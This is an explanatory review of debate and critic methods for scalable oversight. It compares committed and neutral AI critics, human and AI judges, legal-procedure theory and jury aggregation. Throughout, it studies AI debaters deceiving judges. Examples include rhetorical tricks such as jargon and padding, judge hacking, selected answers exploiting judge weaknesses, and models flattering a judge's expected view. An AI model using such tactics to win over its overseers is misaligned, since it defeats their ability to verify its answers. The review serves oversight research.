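The post adds olympiad-style mathematics, where debate's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 alone, 74.6 with a full debate and 68.2 with a consultant, so debate beat consultancy only because the consultant made the judge worse. The larger Qwen judge improved from 64.1 alone to 70.9 with the critic's opening, while the smaller Qwen judge scored 62.5 both ways. Across eight combinations of models and subject, the post reports five gains over consultancy, but the critic's opening clearly improved on the judge alone in only four.

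All of these results depend on knowing which answers are right, and even on programming tasks the answer key can be wrong. In earlier debates on a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, the judge appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when it worked alone. The team then examined the tasks and found that many of the tests were faulty. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters' programs produced ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was counted as an error.

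Grading mathematics by the final answer has a related problem, because faulty reasoning can produce a correct number. In one pilot debate, the critic approved a solution without checking the step that the rest depended on, and the answer happened to be right. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with research proposals or experimental designs, which have no answer key, but have not tested this. With so few pairs, they also cannot fully separate the critic's advantage from the models' general ability.

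### What happens as the gap widens?

A judge far weaker than the debaters has the most to gain from a good critic, but it may not be able to follow the critic's arguments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* reports debates with judges and debaters of many strengths, on 20 questions from each of four collections. Two of the collections, on common misconceptions and on logic, have no articles. In the other two, the researchers hid the article from the judge. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

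Judges with greater general ability were more accurate on three of the four collections, including both that had no article. More able debaters were no better at misleading the judge, presumably because each faced an equally able opponent. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge raises accuracy and that improving the debaters does not undo the gain.

The paper's headline estimate is less encouraging, at 51.7% success for a judge rated 400 points below the debaters. That is the highest of the four oversight games the paper studies (the others range from 9.4% to 13.5%), but a judge guessing between two answers would succeed 50% of the time. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the tested models' ratings span only 274 points.

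### Does a critic lead to better answers?

A developer who uses a judge's verdict as a reward cares less about the judge's accuracy than about the answers that result. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). In best-of-N selection, a model produces several answers and a judge picks the one it rates highest. The model isn't trained, but choosing from more answers exploits the judge's weaknesses more, as training would.

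For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. The questions were programming problems, puzzles from the original ARC-AGI set and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated how likely each solution was to be right.

Without a critic, the judge selected worse programs when it had more to choose from. Its ratings rose while the share of correct programs fell, because it was picking programs that only looked right. When the judge first read a critique of each program, this problem largely disappeared and more of the selected programs were correct. Letting the proposer reply improved results further on the programming problems and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. Extra time for the proposer to think could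 not account for the gains on the programming problems and puzzles, and on the proofs it worked better than debate.

Replies helped on two of the three tasks, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches add nothing. One possible reason for the difference is that Arcadia Alignment forbade the critic from conceding, so a correct solution needed someone to defend it.

Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing to the accuracy of the chosen answers. A follow-up analysis in the post suggests that extra critiques help when the judge's ratings are averaged over them, but that choosing the harshest ones contributes little. The experiment had only 28 questions, so it could not detect small effects. A harsher critic may also matter more once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

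One of the programming problems shows how little the judge may verify. The program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. For a network made up of a centre and two neighbours, it gave 6. One critique worked through this case and also got 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique said the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the critique and the program are both wrong, because the answer is 5. From the centre, the first move always reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The judge had to reply with a single word, so it could not write out the calculation.

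## Should the critic be a neutral checker or a committed opponent?

A judge can learn from the mere fact that a critic objects only if the critic sometimes approves. In an invented example, an AI system gives 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong. A critic that is free to approve answers objects to 24 of the wrong ones and 7 of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 30% to 77% (24 of 31), and an approval lowers it to about 9% (6 of 69).

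A committed critic objects to all 100 answers. After an objection, an answer still has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the judge has to check what each objection claims, and she has 100 objections to check instead of 31.

The committed critic may find more real flaws, though. Suppose it points out the real flaw in 29 of the 30 wrong answers, while the free critic objects to 24 of them and points out the real flaw in each. Suppose also that the judge, after checking, upholds 90% of the genuine objections and 20% of the bogus ones.

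| Critic | What the judge does | Wrong answers rejected, of 30 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Trusts every objection | 24 | 7 |
| Free | Checks every objection | About 22 | About 1 |
| Committed | Trusts every objection | 30 | 70 |
| Committed | Checks every objection | About 26 | 14 |

When the judge checks objections, a committed critic catches about four more wrong answers than a neutral one, but the judge also rejects about 13 more right answers. If she upheld only 5% of the bogus objections, she would reject three or four right answers instead of 14, and the committed critic would look much better. The choice of critic therefore depends a great deal on how well the judge verifies objections.

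### Why a neutral checker may find less

A free critic rewarded for correct opinions can have little reason to search hard for errors. In the example, a critic that approves everything without reading it is right 70 times in 100, and the free critic's checking raises this to 87. If the answering system improves until only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, approving everything is right 95 times, and even perfect checking adds only five points. A committed critic gets no reward for approving, so it has a reason to examine every answer even when errors are rare.

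A neutral critic may also sincerely approve a wrong answer, because copies of one model tend to share mistakes. Elasky and Nakasako ran coding and reasoning tests in which both participants chose their positions freely. When both were wrong, judges tended to endorse plausible-sounding arguments, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Although ordering a critic to object gives it no new knowledge, it stops the critic from settling for its first impression, and a longer search may turn up an input on which a program fails.

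Permission to agree does not make a critic neutral if it still gains only from rejections, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. When asked for a critique, the model had to produce one even if the summary was perfect. It could separately estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a particular critique was valid and helpful. A developer could therefore have it look for flaws as a committed critic and use its estimates to filter the critiques.

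In one study, paid reviewers looked for as many faults as they could find in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model and sorted by its estimate of their helpfulness. In some of the summaries, a person had planted a flaw to mislead readers. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the critiques.

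The people who had planted the flaws then judged the reviewers' criticisms. They considered 73% valid when reviewers had worked alone and 71% when they had help. Reviewers with help wrote more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39, so someone who had to answer every criticism would face more false ones.

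Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could say what was wrong with it. Even large models seemed to recognise flaws they could not or did not put into words. This is an argument for letting a critic give its opinion as well as its objections, because it can then report a doubt it cannot explain. However, the judge must take that doubt on trust because there is nothing to verify.

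Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programs written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model trained on people's ratings of its critiques. To obtain errors with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent around 50 minutes reviewing a typical program but caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

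CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The team found that it could trade one problem against the other. For each program it generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ*n*,

where *r* is a trained model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, *n* is the number of passages the critique attacks, and λ is a weight that the team sets. Raising λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false or petty complaints. In effect, λ is a dial between a cautious checker and a determined fault-finder. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best training data, because comparing them would require a separate and expensive round of data collection for each.

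People could remove some of the false complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's draft critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read its critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged while the 6% does not, and because reading a critique may sway a reviewer. Even so, about three quarters of the reported problems did not lead to a serious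 correction, so a critique from CriticGPT justified rechecking an answer but was a poor reason to reject it.

Developers have long since replaced the models in both experiments, so these rates do not describe current critics. The trade-off is likely to persist, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given flaw, but also to include a mistake. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer task, spotting deliberately sabotaged AI safety research, and found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge. However, the work is unfinished, and its results are so noisy that even the best method's lead over the lone judge could be chance.

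### Letting the system choose its side

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that letting an AI system choose what to argue for can be safe under the right training, even if the system might be working against its supervisors. In open consultancy, the system picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the probability that the judge assigns to that answer. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, training pushes the system towards the truth, whatever it would otherwise prefer. On new questions, the user adopts the answer that the system picks.

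A single consultant that chooses which side to argue can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose, with invented figures, that she scores true cases at 52 out of 100 on average and false ones at 50, but any single score may be 20 points too high or too low. In a debate, she compares one true case with one false case, and chance decides most verdicts. A consultant that cannot predict her errors gets a higher average score by picking the true side every time, so its answers are always right.

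Being free to choose a side also lets a system reason openly. Suppose a question depends on a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A debater with an assigned side takes a risk by starting the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support its opponent. A committed critic takes the same risk when it attacks a sound answer. A critic that is free to choose its side can do the calculation first and then report the result, whichever side it supports.

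In the comments on Roger's post, one researcher pointed out that debate could have the same advantage if the reward for winning also trained the model's initial choice of answer, and Roger agreed. Another disputed that true arguments are more convincing than false ones when nobody opposes them. This researcher could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but in a debate she would see both and have to choose. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, but considered it an open question when this would begin to matter.

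The second objection is serious for free critics. If a wrong answer is presented so well that approving it is easier than explaining what is wrong, a critic that gains by convincing the judge will approve it, just when the judge most needs an objection. Open consultancy has the same weakness. If the false side is more convincing on some question, a hostile consultant can pick it every time, whereas a consultant assigned a side at random would defend the truth half the time. The method also doesn't catch sincere mistakes, since at best it reveals what the system believes.

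### Arguing against one's own belief

A committed critic regularly has to attack answers it believes are right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured how well models do this. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another from both sides, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

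All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This helps a judge with a committed critic, because the critic's insincere objections should succeed less often than its sincere ones.

However, another model, GPT-5-chat, rated arguments that went against their author's belief as clearer and more relevant than sincere ones. It compared the arguments in pairs, without being told what their authors believed. The insincere arguments also tended to offer more evidence and attack the other side more. A judge who went by the quality of the writing would therefore tend to favour the critic when it was insincere.

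The judge's own opinions may explain part of the persuasive advantage. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whichever debater argued for it. If similar training gave the debaters and the judge similar opinions, a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's too. The questions also have no agreed answers, so nobody can say whether the more persuasive side was right.

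Before some debates in the experiment, the researchers let a model choose its side and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it. The models often switched to the view they expected the judge to hold, which they rarely did without such a description. A free critic might likewise tell a judge what she wants to hear, but a committed critic has to object even if the judge likes the answer.

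When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in five of the six model pairings. A critic that always speaks last may therefore win some arguments it should lose.

### Two advocates or one investigator

Economists and psychologists had already studied a similar choice in courts. In an adversarial procedure, two opposing parties make their cases to an impartial judge. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence for both sides.

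*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two paid partisans may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. In a simplified version of its model, an official can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or change nothing. There may be evidence for A and, separately, evidence for B. If both are found, they cancel out and the official changes nothing. The official cannot see how hard anyone has searched, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

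Suppose a search on one side costs the searcher *K* and finds evidence with probability *x*. Paying a neutral investigator when nothing changes would reward idleness, so the official offers a bonus for evidence that leads to a change. Searching one side earns the bonus with probability *x*. Searching both earns it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), since evidence on both sides cancels out. The second search therefore changes the chance of a bonus by

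2*x*(1 − *x*) − *x* = *x*(1 − 2*x*).

When *x* is above one half, a second search lowers the investigator's chance of earning the bonus. If *x* is 0.6, the investigator earns it 60% of the time with one search and 48% of the time with two, so no bonus, however large, will get the investigator to search both sides. An investigator who has found evidence for A would also have a reason to hide any evidence for B.

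Two advocates do not have this conflict. The official pays one only if A wins and the other only if B wins, so neither can earn anything without searching. Advocates are cheaper even when a neutral investigator would do the work. If *x* is 0.25, the investigator needs a bonus of at least 8*K*, which comes to 3*K* on average for searches that cost 2*K*. Each advocate needs a bonus of about 5.3*K* and earns it 18.75% of the time, so the two together cost 2*K* on average, exactly what their searches cost. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to pay that also depends on the information an expert supplies. Partisans still cost less than impartial experts.

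### What silence reveals

An adversarial procedure can also do better when nobody needs an incentive to search. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, assumes that an arbitrator who investigates alone is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. He still finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one party.

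A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Anna and Ben are equally likely to be right. Anna can prove the truth 80% of the time and Ben 40% of the time, but each speaks up only when the proof helps their own case. If both stay silent, either Anna is right but lacks proof (10% of all cases) or Ben is right but lacks proof (30%). The arbitrator should therefore rule for Ben, and errs in 10% of all cases. An investigator who finds the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, has to guess in the other 40% and errs in 20% of all cases.

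The gain in this example comes from knowing who is better informed. If Anna and Ben could each prove the truth 60% of the time, their silence would not be evidence for either side, and the arbitrator would also err in 20% of cases.

The answer is less one-sided in other models. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that each party produces its most favourable evidence and that the court works from the difference between them, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties have better information, the investigator has no bias, and neither procedure is always better. Similarly, the midpoint between the highest and lowest of ten measurements is a better estimate than their average if errors are spread evenly between fixed limits, but a worse one if errors follow a bell curve.

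### Experiments on legal procedure

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether an adversarial hearing can counteract a judge's bias. They first gave some participants a reason to expect guilt. Then either one person presented the evidence for both sides, or two opposing lawyers presented one side each. The expectation influenced the verdict less when opposing lawyers presented the case. The experiment tested how people weigh evidence already collected, so it does not show that advocates are better at searching for evidence.

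Block, Parker and Dusek's *Fact-Finding in the Legal Procedure* (1998) experimentally compared inquisitorial and adversarial procedures as ways of finding facts. In the version that Block and others published in 2000, the inquisitorial procedure brought out a damaging fact more often when one party knew it and the other had no hint of it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue. This resembles Elasky and colleagues' condition that an AI critic must spot errors better than the judge.

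### From courts to AI critics

The argument about paying for searches applies only partly to AI models. A developer does not have to pay a model and can order it to examine both sides of a question. But training affects how thoroughly the model does this, and if the reward depends only on the verdict, a model that reports both strengths and flaws gains nothing from findings that cancel out. When the developer can test an objection directly, for instance by running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, it can reward valid objections themselves, which gives a neutral critic a good reason to search. The case for a committed critic is therefore strongest where objections are hard to test, but its bogus objections also do the most harm there.

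The argument from silence needs more care when the critic is a language model. In the case of Anna and Ben, a party could withhold a proof but not forge one, whereas a language model can invent a bug as easily as it can report a real one. A committed critic is also never silent. The judge can still learn from what the critic fails to supply, such as an input on which the program fails, but only for kinds of flaws that a competent critic could demonstrate.

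The parties to a lawsuit also have different information because they lived through different events, whereas two copies of a model given the same material have the same information. An adversarial procedure cannot reveal a fact that neither copy has.

Lying can be costly in court. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, build such a cost into their model, in which parties may misrepresent the evidence but pay a price for doing so. A developer could impose a similar cost on a critic. Suppose it gains one point when the judge upholds an objection, loses three when she dismisses one, and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance that she upholds it, objecting pays only when

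*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0,

that is, when *p* is above 75%. The critic still earns points only by objecting, so it has a reason to search, but its silence now tells her something. The penalty is only as good as the judge, however. A bogus objection that would fool her four times out of five still earns the critic 0.2 points on average.

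## How well do human judges with little time and knowledge decide?

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, people without expertise in the subject read short debates between AI models and chose the right answer between 52% and 70% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. Judges in the reading experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues did much better, at 84% and 88%, but they had software that checked every quotation against the story, which the judges in the three newer studies lacked.

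### One debate on an unfamiliar subject

Carro and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 507 responses from five experiments. Each participant judged one exchange about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges therefore read at most 600 words, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

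One debate is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that the flights were not viable. The honest debater cites Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The opponent argues, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but other judges must decide which debater to believe.

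Of the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. After correcting for the number of tests, a change this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. But with only 92 people, the final 57.6% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

Accuracy started low because roughly half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Only 20% of these judges chose the true statement before the debate, compared with 62% of the others. If the debate had only made everyone forget their opinions and guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise would be more than half of the observed gain.

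Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. If the judges had been guessing, about half of each group would have changed their answer. The debates therefore seem to have given them some information about which side was right.

How much a debate helps depends on how many judges start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who started with one and from 62% to 70% among the rest, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. At these rates, if only one in ten judges held the false belief, overall accuracy would rise from about 58% to 68%.

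Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. Of 80 judges who questioned a single consultant, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. The consultancy group's final accuracy was about nine points lower than the debate group's, but chance could explain that gap, so the case for debate here depends on how judges changed their answers. The consultancy group also started ten points more accurate, which left it less room to improve.

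A separate experiment tested whether the correction carried over to a related question. After the debate on American policy, for instance, the researchers asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned that supersonic airliners existed should find this easier. Accuracy was 58.4% on the new questions, compared with 50.6% on the original ones before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but their margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

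### Judges who already have a view

Many people have strong opinions about COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics to act as judges. They assessed 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had reference sources to cite. The judges could ask questions.

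People whose general beliefs are correct can still misjudge a specific claim. One of the claims is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work might reject it because it sounds like an argument against wearing them.

| Judges | Arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
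| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantage differed because consultants made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. It is unclear from the figures why consultants affected the two groups differently.

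The consultant argued without an opponent and defended a false position about half the time. Judges resisted false arguments more than true ones, but false arguments still often persuaded them. In the 83 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge accepted the correction 75% of the time. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge was still right afterwards only 49% of the time.

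Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

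The sceptics were not very biased on the claims themselves. Before a debate they were right 62.0% of the time, almost as often as the mainstream judges, whereas the judges with false beliefs in the supersonic aircraft study and its companions were right 20% of the time. The COVID-19 experiment is therefore a mild test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief. Its 896 sessions also relied on 68 people who each judged many claims, so individual habits could have affected the result more than if each session had had a different judge.

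### Could an AI model judge instead?

Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas with demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19 like those of the human judges. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. The team also tested AI judges, but not people, on claims about climate change.

The newer experiments give less reason for optimism. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same kind of debates as their human participants did. These are the results when the models received no instructions about what to believe.

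| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information. Even the small models had more knowledge than the people did, but all three lost accuracy.

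Much of that loss comes from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The researchers could detect this preference for the first speaker because they showed every debate in both orders. A developer who used only one order might mistake it for good or bad judgment.

To compare the models with people who held false beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to believe something false about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. These tests are part of the evidence for the claim that people correct themselves and weaker models do not, but they are hard to interpret. The instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned point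 of view and to change its mind for a good enough reason, so a model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

### Rhetorical tricks

Debaters can also win votes by the way they present a case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent person, chosen because readers of the original story had tended to suspect them. The debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any. The judge read six speeches but not the story. After exclusions, there were 369 human judges, who each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they found the culprit.

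In four of the 68 debates, neither side used a trick. In the others, one side used one of these four.

| Trick | What the debater does | Shift towards that debater, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Builds its later speeches around the facts in its opening | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Repeats one kind of faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing | 7.2 |
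| Length | Makes the same case with more words and an extra reason | 11.1 |

Taken together, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whoever used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, because only 72 to 76 people saw each, so we can't tell from this experiment which tricks work, or whether all of them do.

First speakers won 66.9% of debates when they used a trick and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half the difference. When neither speaker used a trick, first speakers won 70.8%, so they gained nothing visible from using tricks, and the whole effect appears when second speakers used them. But only 72 people judged the debates without tricks, so the 70.8% could easily be ten points off.

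The way Liu and colleagues selected debates probably made the tricks look more effective than they would be in a real exchange. They first showed each debate to six AI judges and kept it only if the trick moved at least one judge toward the debater using it and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Their estimate therefore applies to tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, though training a debater to win would select for tricks in a similar way.

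The second choice matters more for the question of who should expose false claims. To add a trick, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore still answering the original argument, and could not point out that the jargon was empty or that a third option existed. The experiment shows that these tricks can influence a judge when nobody exposes them, but not whether an opponent could undo the effect, as an opponent is supposed to do in debate.

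More worryingly, the judges learned little even from debates without tricks. They found the culprit in about 51% of those debates and about 52% of debates with a trick. The tricks did not lower average accuracy because the honest and dishonest sides used them equally often. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, and the innocent suspects were tempting choices, so judges might have done even worse without the speeches.

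In one story, about a stolen necklace, the debater accusing an innocent colonel points to his jacket's large pockets. One judge found this more convincing than marks in the carpet, which were the better clue. Among judges who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence or giving them a checklist. The idea is plausible but untested, and in another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

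Judges seldom noticed the tricks. About 55% reported some biased arguing when one side had used a trick, but so did 49% when neither had. The 88 people who correctly named the side with the trick voted for that side less often than the others did (48% versus 63%). They were no better at finding the culprit, however, since a judge who spots a trick still doesn't know whether the side using it is right.

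Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Liu and colleagues treat the difference as an effect of speaking order, but the stories where the honest side spoke first may have been easier. Showing each debate in both orders, as in the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, would have separated the two explanations.

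A judge's confidence doesn't reliably indicate her accuracy either. In the experiments on science and technology, people were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer who kept only those confident verdicts would have discarded nearly three quarters of the total. In the detective stories, people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Developers therefore need to measure whether confident verdicts are more accurate on each kind of question.

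### Random and systematic errors

A judge who errs at random does less harm than one who makes the same mistake every time. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right on any question, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Random errors also tend to cancel out in training. An honest debater who wins 60 debates in 100 receives more reward than a dishonest one who wins 40, and the difference becomes clear over thousands of debates.

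Now suppose a question contains a trap, and each judge has only a 40% chance of answering it correctly. A majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time, so adding judges makes the group more likely to choose the wrong answer. More training debates do not help either, because judges reward the same falsehood in each one.

A shift of 8.6 points can be enough to make lying the better strategy. If the honest side would normally win 55% of debates, a dishonest opponent who alone used an effective trick would reduce that to about 46%. If both sides used the trick, its effect might cancel out, but training would then reward both for jargon or padding. Judging errors that favour only the false side are worse, because an honest debater cannot exploit them. The jacket with large pockets may be such a case, since it naturally supports the accusation against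 the wrong man.

Debaters can also look for the judge's weak points. A judge who is reliably wrong about 1 claim in 100 would seldom meet one of those claims if claims came up at random, but a debater who chooses how to divide an argument may be able to steer the dispute towards one every time. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge will perform well against an opponent that knows her weaknesses. When debaters learn to exploit such weaknesses during training, it is called judge hacking.

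### Would a jury do better?

Different people may fall for different things, so a jury can correct its members' systematic errors, but only if they do not share them. Suppose each of three judges always gets a particular 20% of questions wrong. If they all fail on the same questions, their majority verdict is also wrong 20% of the time. If no two fail on the same question, the majority is always right.

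In a 2025 list of research topics, Geoffrey Irving suggested using several judges per debate. Voudouris, Witte and Akata took the idea further in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that diverse juries might reduce the danger from systematic errors, but that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. They leave open how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should talk to each other, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models.

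Carro and colleagues tried several versions with human judges.

| How the group worked | Sample | Accuracy before | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

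The weighted vote produced the highest score of any arrangement with human judges, but most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% came from the debate. The voters came from three experiments in which individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. A majority vote added about 4 points to that, and a weighted vote about 7. With only 72 groups, either difference could be due to chance. The groups also never met, because the researchers formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate.

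The members' initial beliefs still mattered a great deal. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members of a group had begun with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had begun with the false one.

Talking to one another raised jurors' average confidence from 66 to 71 but did not change their accuracy. They met in chat rooms for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. A developer who took the jurors' growing confidence as a sign of better judgment would be misled, much as with a consultant.

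Juries of AI models gave equally modest results. After a debate, the majority vote was right 53.8% of the time with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of jury size than it seems, because the researchers had instructed some judges to hold the true belief and others the false one, and gave each side the majority in half the juries. If every judge had followed its instructions, the vote would have been right exactly half the time, regardless of jury size.

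Forcing the copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. In juries of three where agreement was optional, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs 17.7% of the time.

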